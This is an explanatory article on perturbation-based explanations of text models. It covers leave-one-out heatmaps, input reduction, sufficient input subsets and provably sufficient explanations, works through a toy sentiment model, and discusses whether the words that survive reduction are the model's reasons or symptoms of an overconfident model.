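# Minimal Sufficient Inputs and Token Substitution as Explanations of Text Models

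## Explaining an output by changing the input

A perturbation method explains a text model's output by changing the input and observing the effect on the output. Researchers apply such methods after training to models that were not designed to be interpretable, such as film-review classifiers, summarisers and the large language models behind chatbots. Input reduction, for example, repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model, for as long as the prediction stays the same. HotFlip estimates which single token swap would most change the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Both grew out of the simpler practice of removing one word at a time and measuring how much each removal weakens the prediction. Researchers disagree about whether the results count as explanations, and much of the dispute arises because words like "important" have several meanings.

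### Tokens, confidence and gradients

A text model computes with numbers, so a program must first convert the text into them. The program splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred, fixed during training. Tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. In the short examples common in this literature, one word is usually one token, and people use the two terms interchangeably.

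A classifier turns the embeddings into a probability for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest probability, and researchers call that probability the model's confidence, although predictions made with a confidence of 0.95 are not guaranteed to be right 95% of the time. A language model has no fixed list of labels, but it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply, which researchers can track much as they track confidence in a label.

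Because embeddings are numbers, we can ask how the output would respond if one of those numbers rose by a tiny amount. The gradient gives this rate of change, or slope, for every input number, and a single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. Multiplying each slope by the change in its number and adding the results gives a linear estimate of the effect on the output. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language processing, points out that a part of the input can matter and still have a gradient of zero. A similar problem arises when a model's confidence is near 0.999, because tiny changes to the input barely move it, while deleting the right word may lower it sharply. Text adds to the problem because deleting or replacing a word is a jump, and no real word's embedding is only a tiny distance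 from that of "good".

### Leave-one-out importance

The plain version of the idea needs no gradient. Run the model on the full text, run it again with one word missing, and take the difference. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of word $x_i$ in a text $x$ with predicted label $y$ as

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

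where $f$ is the model's confidence and $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. If confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.40 when a word goes, the word scores 0.50. Colour every word by its score and the result is a heatmap, probably the most familiar picture in the whole field.

In an influential early study, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained three networks on sentences from film reviews. For each word, they measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the *correct* label when they erased it. Feng and colleagues score the *predicted* label instead, which is better if the aim is to explain what the model did, including its mistakes. Sentiment words had high importance scores, especially in the more accurate networks. "Greatest" averaged 9.463 in the most accurate network and 0.742 in the least accurate. Some words had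 negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. One was "revelatory" in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams".

Leave-one-out requires one extra run of the model per word. The gradient can be used to approximate the results for every word with one forward and one backward pass. This approximation treats deleting a word as setting its embedding to zero, so each number in the embedding changes by minus itself. The estimated loss of confidence is then the dot product of the embedding and the gradient. Feng and colleagues found that in their experiments the approximation picked the same words for removal as leave-one-out.

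Researchers still use these methods on large language models. *AttriBoT* (2024) applies leave-one-out to the sources in a prompt, scoring each by how far the log-likelihood of the model's response falls without it. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to trace a next-token prediction back to earlier tokens. The main complaint is now the amount of computation, as prompts run to many thousands of tokens. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that if the model's response to partial deletions is smooth enough, a condition they call stability, the number of runs needed to estimate every leave-one-out value to a chosen accuracy does not depend on the length of the prompt.

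### Enough, necessary, or different

A high score on a heatmap is less informative than it seems. Someone who asks which words were important may want to know which words are enough to produce the output, which are necessary for it (removing them changes the output), or what change to the input would produce a different output. A method that answers one of these questions well can be useless for the others.

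Two examples show the difference between "enough" and "necessary". *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) uses a review that describes a film as "boring and disappointing". If a classifier outputs "negative" whenever either word is present, it follows an OR rule, so each word is enough and neither is necessary. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "I hate women", which illustrates an AND rule. A good hate-speech detector should flag this sentence but not "I hate oranges" or the bare mention of women, so "hate" and "women" are both necessary and neither is enough alone.

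| Words present | OR: "boring", "disappointing" | AND: "hate", "women" |
|---|---|---|
| both | negative | hateful |
| only the first | negative | not hateful |
| only the second | negative | not hateful |
| neither | not negative | not hateful |

Leave-one-out measures only whether a word is necessary. Suppose confidence is 1 when the rule fires and 0 otherwise. Under the OR rule, either word is enough on its own, so removing one leaves the confidence at 1 and both words score 0. A heatmap of the review is then blank, even though the verdict depends entirely on those two words. The AND rule needs both words, so removing either one drops the confidence to 0 and both score 1.

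Liaw and colleagues note that Shapley values, a popular alternative to leave-one-out, average a word's effect over all subsets of the other words, whereas leave-one-out measures the effect of one deletion from the full text. But in the table's example, every word has a Shapley value of exactly one half under both OR and AND, so the averaged scores do not distinguish the two rules.

Sets of words explain these cases better than single words do. A minimal sufficient input is a part of the input that yields the same output on its own, but no longer does if anything more is removed. The OR case has two of these, each a single word, and the AND case has one, the pair. To study necessity, one can look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the output, as Li and colleagues did with hotel reviews in the second half of their study. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies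 in Between)* (2024) credits Dabkowski and Gal with the terms "smallest sufficient region" and "smallest destroying region" for these two kinds of set. The smallest sufficient region has one word under OR and two under AND, while the smallest destroying region has two under OR and one under AND.

Real models, even very simple ones, mix these patterns. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three on-off features weighted 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which outputs 1 when the total reaches 0.5. With all three on, the first is necessary (without it the total is 0.2) but not enough (alone it gives 0.4). Either of the other two can be turned off, but not both. Even someone who can see every weight would still have to work out which features are necessary and which are enough. The paper also reports that, on tables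 of income and credit data, editing features outside the top three, as ranked by the scoring methods LIME and SHAP, could produce more output-changing examples than editing any of the top three. This evidence comes from tables rather than text, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring necessity from a ranking.

Sufficiency and necessity also come in degrees. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines the probability of sufficiency as the chance of the output given the feature, and the probability of necessity as the chance of the feature given the output. It compares them to a classifier's precision and recall. If the four rows of the table are equally likely, a word has sufficiency 1 and necessity 2/3 under the OR rule, and sufficiency 1/2 and necessity 1 under the AND rule. The necessity of 2/3 differs from the leave-one-out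 score of 0 because it covers all the inputs that get the output, while leave-one-out covers only this one. These probabilities depend partly on the choice of texts to compare. If "hate" appears in nine texts out of ten, independently of "women", the sufficiency of "women" under the AND rule rises from 1/2 to 9/10, although the model is the same.

The explanation also depends on how a word is removed. Deleting it may leave a fragment unlike anything in the training data (an off-distribution input), which makes it impossible to tell whether the output changed because the word was missing or because the text was strange. Balkır and colleagues instead blank out groups of words and have a language model fill the gaps with fluent text. They train this model only on neutral, non-hateful sentences. Otherwise it might generate hateful text around the word "women", and the word would look sufficient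 for the classifier's verdict when the generated text was responsible.

Explaining what change would give a different output requires naming a replacement. A counterfactual example explains an output by showing a minimally edited input that receives a different one. Replacing "women" with "oranges", for example, should remove the hateful verdict. In the OR review, changing only one of the listed words doesn't change the output, because the other word still triggers the rule. Madsen and colleagues report that social scientists generally regard contrastive explanations, which compare one case with another, as better suited to people. An adversarial example is also an altered input with a new output, but the new output is an error, and a competent reader's answer stays the same.

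### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what determines the model's output, while plausibility is how natural or convincing an explanation or edited input looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers keep confusing the two and that this is dangerous. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong explanation of it.

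They also show why user studies cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though the heatmaps had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They therefore exclude human judgement, including human labels of the right evidence, from tests of faithfulness. They doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful and want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, a position that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also adopts.

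A recent experiment shows how easily the two criteria can be confused. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, computed leave-one-out scores for passages given to classifiers built from language models, and checked whether the top-scoring passage was one that human annotators had marked as evidence. They compared this with their own method, which predicts the scores from the model's attention weights. On questions where removing a single marked passage changed the answer's probability, leave-one-out was about one point behind in one of their models. Where removing any single marked passage made no difference, the gap was 20 to 30 points. Some of those questions are examples of the OR case, in which the document contains the evidence twice and removing one copy leaves the other. But agreement with annotators is a test of plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, and Cheng and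 colleagues say they want evidence relevant to the question, whatever the model relied on. A zero for a duplicated passage accurately reports the effect of removing that passage, but it doesn't mean that the passage played no part.

### A model small enough to check by hand

With a real network nobody has the true account of an output to hold an explanation against. A toy model gets round this. Let a sentiment classifier start from a score of −0.5 and add a weight for every occurrence of these words:

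| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| great | +1.5 |
| fun | +1.0 |
| dull | −1.0 |
| awful | −2.5 |
| Tuesday | −3.0 |

All other words weigh 0. The weight on "Tuesday" is an accident of the training data; perhaps the few reviews that mentioned the day happened to be savage. The logistic function then turns the score $s$ into the probability of "positive":

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 for "positive", so the model outputs "positive" when the score is above 0 and "negative" when it is below. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so increasing the score from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.731, while increasing it from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993.

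The review "A great cast, a dull plot, but great fun" has a score of −0.5 + 1.5 − 1.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.924 for "positive". If a review mentions Tuesday, an explanation based on the day of the week could be entirely faithful, but most readers would find it absurd.

When a procedure strips a real model's input down to the few words that still produce the same output, readers often find the result absurd. One view is that the surviving words are the model's reasons, however strange they look, because they are enough to produce the output by themselves. Feng and colleagues defend a second view, that these words are symptoms of a defective model, which still assigns high confidence to its outputs when no person could make sense of the input. A third view is that the only explanations are readable counterfactuals, which are natural sentences close to the original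 that receive a different output.

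## The view that the surviving words are the model's reasons

If a classifier sees only the word "great" and still outputs "positive", then "great" is enough for that output. Anyone can check this by running the model on that one word. A heatmap is harder to check because it scores each word without showing what the model would output if given only the high-scoring words. The surviving words can also seem odd to people without that counting against them. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, those words may accurately describe a model that behaves oddly.

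"Enough" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a sameness test, which is the rule for deciding whether a changed input still gives the same output, and a replacement for the missing words. The methods below differ mainly in these choices.

### Input reduction

After each deletion, Feng and colleagues score the remaining words again to choose the next one to delete. The reduced input is the last text that keeps the model's original prediction. They check only the predicted label, so the model's confidence may fall as words are deleted.

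With leave-one-out scores, reducing a text of $n$ words can therefore take about $n^2/2$ runs of the model. The gradient approximation needs only one forward and one backward pass per deletion:

$$g(x_i \mid x) \approx e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(y \mid x)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of word $x_i$. In the toy model, the estimate for each word is its weight times $p(1-p)$. For the review "A great cast, a dull plot, but great fun", $p(1-p)$ is 0.070, so the estimated loss is 0.105 for "great" and 0.070 for "fun". The true losses are 0.193 and 0.107. Both estimates are too small, but they rank the words correctly, and reduction uses only the ranking.

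The whole reduction of the toy review runs as follows.

| Word deleted | Words left | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | A great cast, a dull plot, but great fun | 0.924 |
| dull | A great cast, a plot, but great fun | 0.971 |
| A, cast, a, plot, but (one at a time) | great great fun | 0.971 |
| fun | great great | 0.924 |
| great | great | 0.731 |
| great | nothing | 0.378 (output: "negative") |

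Reduction removes "dull" first because its score is negative, at −0.047. The five words with no weight follow in any order. The procedure stops at "great" because the model outputs "negative" for an empty text. "Fun" alone would also have kept the label, at 0.622. The review therefore has more than one minimal sufficient input under this sameness test, including "great" and "fun", but reduction reports only one.

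Feng and colleagues add a beam search to find the shortest remainders. It follows several candidate texts at once, and at each step it tries deleting any of the $k$ least important words instead of only the least important one. They cap the beam size $k$ at 5 and shrink it as the text gets shorter. With $L$ words left, $k$ is the larger of 1 and $\min(5, L-3)$, so once four words remain, the search deletes only the least important word.

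The experiments covered three tasks and shortened only one part of the input in each. For questions about a paragraph, they shortened the question and required the model to keep selecting exactly the same stretch of text as its answer. For pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether the first entails or contradicts the second, they shortened the second sentence. For questions about a picture, they shortened the question. An average of 2.27 words remained for the paragraph questions, 1.50 for the sentence pairs and 2.30 for the picture questions. The model's confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose a little on the third.

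One question about a picture, "What color is the flower?", was cut to "flower?", and the model still answered "yellow", with its confidence falling from 0.827 to 0.819. On the view that the surviving words are the model's reasons, this is informative because it shows that the model did not need to be asked about colour. Someone who saw only its correct answer to the full question would probably have assumed that it did. Most reduced inputs make much less sense than this one, and people who see only the reduced inputs do far worse at the tasks.

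### Sufficient input subsets

Input reduction stops at the first deletion that changes the prediction, so it never discovers whether a further deletion would bring the prediction back. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, designed a more thorough search. Their sameness test is a threshold $\tau$ on the model's score, and they mask the other words instead of deleting them. Write $x_S$ for the text with every word outside the set $S$ masked. For an input that scores at least $\tau$, they look for a collection of non-overlapping sets $S_1, \ldots, S_K$, called sufficient input subsets (SIS), that meets three criteria:

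1. $f(x_{S_k}) \ge \tau$ for every $k$, so each subset is enough by itself.
2. No smaller set $S' \subset S_k$ has $f(x_{S'}) \ge \tau$, so no subset has words to spare.
3. $f(x_R) < \tau$, where $R$ is all the words outside the collection, so what remains is not enough.

Trying every possible subset is out of the question, since a text of 200 words has $2^{200}$ of them. Carter and colleagues approximate the search with three procedures:

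- BackSelect masks one word at a time, always choosing the word whose loss leaves the score highest, until it has masked the entire text. It records the order.
- FindSIS starts from the fully masked text and restores words in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked. It stops when the score reaches $\tau$, and the restored words are the subset.
- SIScollection sets that subset aside and runs the other two procedures on the remaining words, until those words together score below $\tau$.

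This example uses the toy review again, with a threshold of 0.7 and a mask whose weight is 0, like that of most words in the model. BackSelect masks "dull", then the words with no weight, then "fun", then one "great" and finally the other. FindSIS restores the last "great", reaches 0.731 and stops. The rest of the review still contains the other "great" and also scores 0.731, so the search runs again and returns that word as a second subset. With both words masked, the score is 0.378, and the search ends with two separate subsets, each a single "great".

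This is more informative than the single "great" from input reduction, because it shows that the review contains the same evidence twice. Carter and colleagues prove that the search handles idealised OR and AND rules correctly. Suppose a model computes several scores, each from its own group of words, and each group is just enough for its score to reach the decision threshold. If the model's output is the highest of these scores, the search returns each group separately. If it is the lowest, the search returns all the groups as one subset. For the review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", the search would return "boring" and "disappointing" as separate subsets, whereas leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero.

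The mask is the average of all the word embeddings in the vocabulary. Carter and colleagues compared it with random word substitution by replacing 10,000 randomly chosen words in beer reviews both ways. Both replacements changed the prediction very little on average, with standard deviations of 0.013 for the average embedding and 0.018 for random words. Carter and colleagues rejected deleting the word or using an embedding of zeros because both changed the predictions more. If an input with every word masked scores above the threshold, the method returns no subset, on the grounds that the model reaches that decision by default.

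The search takes on the order of $p^2k$ model runs to find $k$ subsets in a text of $p$ words. For 200 words, the first sweep of BackSelect takes 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 runs. Running each step's candidates in parallel reduces the waiting time to the order of $pk$ steps.

By Proposition 1, masking any one word of a subset that the search returns takes the score below $\tau$, and no smaller set that BackSelect passed through would have been enough. This is weaker than the second criterion, because masking two words together might still leave the score at or above $\tau$. Suppose a model scores "great, not bad" at 0.95, "not bad" at 0.60, "great bad" at 0.50 and "not great" at 0.10, while "great" alone scores 0.90 and the other two words alone score very little. With a threshold of 0.7, BackSelect masks "great" first, because "not bad" is the highest-scoring remaining pair. It therefore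 never tries "great" alone, which would have been enough, and FindSIS returns all three words.

By Proposition 2, masking the whole collection takes the score below $\tau$, unless the collection is the entire text. This answers one objection to treating surviving words as reasons, that a word might be enough by itself even though the model relied on something else in the full text. If masking the collection removes the decision, the collection contained at least some of what supported it. However, the collection may still omit some sufficient subsets. In the toy review with a threshold of 0.6, "fun" would be enough alone, but the search would miss it. Once both occurrences of "great" are gone, "dull" cancels out "fun" and the search stops.

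### What the subsets revealed about beer reviews

Carter and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews whose writers had rated aroma, appearance and palate separately. For each aspect, they trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a text word by word, to predict the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The aroma network was trained on 70,000 reviews. In another 994 reviews, held out from training, human annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect. The researchers counted a predicted aroma rating of at least 0.85 as strongly positive and one of at most 0.45 as strongly negative.

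Most reviews had only one or two subsets, and these were short. The table compares them with subsets built using other methods, which rank words by importance. Carter and colleagues added words in ranked order until the prediction passed the same threshold. One of these methods, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Order of words | Median share of the review | Largest share |
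|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking each word alone | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

When the other methods could pick only as many words as SIS did, their selections often fell well short of the threshold. This is a good reason not to assume that the highest-scoring words in a heatmap are sufficient. However, the comparison somewhat favors SIS, because it is the only method that searches for sufficiency directly.

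To compare the subsets with human annotations, Carter and colleagues fed the network only the annotated sentences and measured how far the prediction moved from its value on the full review. For many reviews it moved a lot. In one case it fell by 0.304 from 0.928, so the annotated sentences were not enough to preserve the prediction. The better the annotated sentences preserved the prediction, the more the subsets tended to lie inside them, with a correlation of 0.49. This is partly expected, because sentences that contain a sufficient subset will usually keep the score up. Still, it suggests that when the subsets lie outside the sentences a person would choose, the network often makes little use of those sentences too.

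A comparison of two networks is better evidence for the view. Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which looks at three neighbouring words at a time, to predict aroma. It was about as accurate as the LSTM, with a correlation of 0.741 between its predictions and the real ratings on test reviews, against 0.756 for the LSTM. When they grouped similar subsets from both networks, "delicious" appeared 56 times as a sufficient subset for the convolutional network and "very nice" 23 times, but neither appeared for the LSTM. The LSTM supplied 70% of a group built around "complex aroma". The convolutional network could therefore predict a good aroma from general praise alone. The accuracy figures don't show this difference, which would matter to anyone choosing between the two networks.

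The subsets from one network were also usually not sufficient for the other. That alone does not settle whether they are reasons or quirks, since either can differ between networks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, ran SIS on models for tasks such as code search and treated the meaningless subsets that remained as a fault, which they call overinterpretation.

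Carter and colleagues also tested SIS on DNA instead of words, where they could check the subsets against an independent standard. They trained 422 networks, each to predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA, and compared the subsets with binding patterns that biologists already knew. The subsets were closer to the known patterns than the other methods' selections were. This supports SIS if the networks had learned the real patterns, which seems a reasonable assumption for accurate networks.

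### Why not search for the words whose removal changes the output?

Carter and colleagues give two reasons for preferring sufficiency to searching for words whose removal changes the model's prediction, as Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did with hotel reviews. First, such a search can produce adversarial artefacts, small changes that happen to change the prediction and that people find hard to interpret. Second, the words it finds depend on the rest of the text. Removing "not" from "not bad" may change the prediction, but "not" by itself doesn't support any prediction. A sufficient subset supports the prediction without the other words.

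The second reason seems better. Removing two words leaves most of a review intact, but masking 96% of its words produces text unlike anything the network saw in training, so the search for sufficient words has at least as much opportunity to find artefacts. Averaged embeddings may make the masking less disruptive, but the input is still abnormal. In the toy model the choice makes no difference, because the smallest set whose removal changes the label consists of the two occurrences of "great", and each occurrence alone is one of the two sufficient subsets.

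### Rules that reduction brings to light

Another, practical argument for the view is that reduction sometimes uncovers a rule that a developer can recognise and test. In *AllenNLP Interpret*, Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) describe a toolkit that runs input reduction, HotFlip and several kinds of heatmap on any model built with the AllenNLP library. Their main example is a model that tags names of people, organisations and locations. They reduced a sentence separately for each tag and found that "named" was enough for the person tag, "at" for the organisation tag and "in downtown" for the location tag.

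None of these is a name. The model was using the surrounding words. That is often sensible, but a developer who reads "in downtown" can guess where the model will go wrong and write sentences to check. Wallace and colleagues also report that a model for sentence pairs output "contradiction" on seeing "politics" in the second sentence, a question-answering model relied on words that the question shared with the passage, and a sentiment model wrongly output "positive" because of the phrase "tony hawk style". They explicitly credit only the tagging rules to input reduction, so the other examples are weaker evidence for the method. They also class input reduction as an adversarial attack, because the words it leaves are usually nonsensical.

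### Guarantees that hold whatever replaces the other words

A subset that is enough when the other words are masked may not be enough when those words are something else. "Great" is sufficient in the toy model under a blank mask, but a review with both "great" and "Tuesday" gets "negative". A stricter definition requires the output to hold for every possible filling. With $g$ for the model's decision, a set $S$ is sufficient in this sense if

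$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S$$

and it is a minimal sufficient reason if no proper subset of $S$ also meets the condition. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) points out that for yes-or-no decisions this is the same thing as an abductive explanation and as a prime implicant, a term from logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to compute such explanations for any model that can be written as a set of logical constraints, using a program that reasons about those constraints.

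The strict definition gives strange results for text. In the toy review, only "dull" can vary freely. If "Tuesday" replaces it, the score is still 0.5 and the output is still "positive". But if "Tuesday" replaces "cast" or "but", the score falls to −0.5 and the output changes. The explanation therefore has to keep all eight other words, including five with no weight, to stop worse words from replacing them. This makes it close to useless, even though its guarantee is perfect.

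La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) met the same problem with real networks in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, so they let each left-out word vary only within a region around its embedding, usually a box containing its nearest neighbours. A similar limit helps with the toy model. If no replacement can be more negative than "dull", one explanation keeps six words: both occurrences of "great", "fun" and any three of the five words without weight. Another drops "fun" but must then keep all five weightless words, which makes seven in total. No word can be removed from either explanation, but the first is shorter. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls an explanation subset-minimal if no smaller part of it would be sufficient, and cardinality-minimal if no other explanation is shorter.

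La Malfa and colleagues used their method to test Anchors, a popular method that looks for words that keep the prediction the same with high probability when the other words vary at random. On film reviews, the Anchors explanations of their fully connected networks kept the prediction 99.6% of the time on average, but only 12.5% of them held throughout the boxes, and none of those for convolutional networks did. Anchors was not designed to guarantee this. The test is also severe, because a box contains points that are not the embedding of any word, so some of the failures may involve inputs that no text could produce.

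The guarantee is useful for detecting bias. La Malfa and colleagues asked whether a prediction could have a robust explanation that left out proper names. For some reviews no such explanation existed, which proves that changing the names within the permitted region could change the prediction. Input reduction and SIS cannot provide such a proof.

Even a strict guarantee applies only to the part of the output that the sameness test compares. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that abductive explanations guarantee the predicted class but not the model's confidence. When "Tuesday" replaces "dull", the toy model still outputs "positive", but its confidence falls from 0.924 to 0.622.

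#### The cost of a guarantee

The usual way to find a subset-minimal explanation is to start with the whole input and try to release one feature at a time. Each attempt needs a verifier, a program that either proves that no permitted change alters the output or produces a counterexample. Verification is NP-complete for neural networks, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. La Malfa and colleagues worked with networks of at most 20,000 parameters, embeddings of five numbers and texts of up to 100 words. Today's language models have many billions of parameters.

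Finding the shortest explanation is harder still. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that for a common type of network the task is NP-complete even with a single fixed mask, like the one SIS uses. If the output must hold for every filling in a region, the problem is in a class that computer scientists believe to be even harder. They also prove that good approximations to the shortest explanation are intractable in the worst case. SIS avoids these difficulties because it does not guarantee that the subset it finds is the shortest.

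Recent work has made sufficiency faster to prove, mostly for images. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike, so that the verifier works on a smaller network. The merging ensures that any subset sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the verifier cannot settle a case on the smaller network, they undo some of the merging and try again. This cut computing time by 36% to 56% on three image collections, although traffic-sign images still took nearly three hours each on average. They also checked subsets from SIS and Anchors, allowing the remaining pixels to change by tiny amounts. At most a quarter were provably sufficient on any collection, and on one collection no SIS subset was.

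*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by releasing many features at once. It calculates a cautious limit on the harm that a whole group could do together, because testing each feature separately would miss cases like the OR rule, where either of two features can be released but not both. For one traffic-sign network, it found an explanation of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while the leading earlier method took 185 seconds to find one of 338. Because the limit is cautious, some of the 322 may be unnecessary, and in any case a person can't take in a list that long as a reason.

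Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead train the network to mark its own sufficient words. During training, the network makes a prediction and marks a subset of the words, then predicts again from that subset alone. The training penalises wrong predictions, a second prediction that differs from the first, and marking too many words. Because the network sees partly masked inputs throughout training, they are less unfamiliar to it. After training, producing an explanation takes about a thousandth of a second, compared with 15 to 23 seconds per text for SIS.

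They tested this on film reviews and sentence pairs, using BERT, a language model from 2018. For each method, they measured how often the prediction stayed the same when a standard mask token replaced every word outside the method's chosen subset.

| Task and method | Share of the text kept | Prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% |
| Film reviews, trained subsets | 29.0% | 98.1% |
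| Sentence pairs, SIS | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| Sentence pairs, trained subsets | 39.0% | 95.9% |

On film reviews, SIS did about as well with fewer words. On sentence pairs, its subsets failed half the time, probably because they were sufficient under one mask and the test used another. The trained subsets were much more reliable on sentence pairs but three times as long. When the networks had to withstand random replacement words, the subsets grew to about half the text on both tasks. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The method can explain only networks trained in this way, so it cannot show why a classifier already in use gave a particular output.

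## The view that the surviving words expose a defective model

Feng and colleagues argue that a good model should lose confidence in its answer when a question no longer makes sense. The models they tested mostly did not, so they did not conclude that input reduction had uncovered the models' reasons.

The experiments date from 2018, and each network was trained for a single task. For questions about a paragraph, the data came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the model was DrQA, which predicts where the answer starts and ends in the passage. The sentence pairs came from the SNLI dataset, and the model was BIMPM. The picture questions came from the VQA dataset, and the model was Show, Ask, Attend and Answer.

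### Questions that shrink to nonsense

According to one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in a new lighting system, and Nikola Tesla used the money for his experiments in Colorado Springs. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", DrQA correctly selected "Colorado Springs experiments" with 0.78 confidence. Reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and DrQA selected the same answer with 0.91 confidence.

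The model BIMPM gave an equally odd result on a pair of sentences. The first describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second is "Two man is dancing on the street". BIMPM output "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.977. When the second sentence was reduced to "dancing", it still output "contradiction", with a confidence of 0.706, even though the people in the first sentence are dancing.

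Another passage says that the Panthers practised for the Super Bowl at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. This table shows each step in the reduction of one question about the passage. DrQA selects "Stanford University" at every step.

| Question | Confidence in start and end of answer | Next word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
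| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | none |

The first deletion removes "Broncos", so nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence hardly changes. The last deletion matters much less to a human reader, yet it roughly halves the confidence. A confidence threshold like the one in SIS could have stopped the search a step earlier, at "Where did practice Super?", but that fragment doesn't name a team either.

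### How people did with the same fragments

To check that the fragments were meaningless, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples from each task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions. In a second test, workers saw each original with two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one from random deletion, and chose between the shortened versions.

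| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. On entailment pairs, people scored below the one in three expected from guessing. On neutral pairs their accuracy barely fell, probably because "neutral" is the natural choice when the second sentence tells you too little. Most preferences were close to even, so the fragments looked nearly random to people, although the picture questions are a partial exception.

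The models' accuracy on these fragments is 100% only because reduction stops before the model's answer changes. The deletions weren't chosen to preserve people's answers, so the test shows that people can't make sense of the fragments, but it doesn't fairly compare people with models.

### Overconfidence and shifting heatmaps

Feng and colleagues propose two causes. The first is overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data. Training rewards a network for putting nearly all its probability on the correct label, but doesn't teach it to assign low confidence to nonsense. Researchers had already found that image classifiers sometimes label pure noise with high confidence. Feng and colleagues class their fragments with these inputs, which they call "rubbish examples".

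Overconfidence often grows late in training, so they also ran input reduction on copies of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data. The earlier copies gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have solved the problem. They argue that rescaling the model's confidence to match its average accuracy would not solve it either, because this doesn't correct the confidence on particular inputs.

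The design of the task probably contributed too. The original SQuAD had no unanswerable questions, so DrQA always had to select some part of the passage. Its confidence measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the others in the passage, and it had no output for "this is not a question". SQuAD 2.0 later added unanswerable questions.

The second proposed cause is that a heatmap can change drastically after one deletion, even when the prediction doesn't. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. In one of their examples, the question is which company won a free advertisement in a contest run by QuickBooks. "Advertisement" was the most important word at the second step of the reduction and the least important at the third, so it was removed next. This helps to explain why a leave-one-out heatmap of the full question, which describes only the first step, can look sensible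 while the end of the reduction looks absurd.

A heatmap can shift without any fault, however. In the "boring and disappointing" review, both words start with a leave-one-out score of 0. Removing "boring" raises the score of "disappointing" to 1, which is correct because the verdict now depends on that word.

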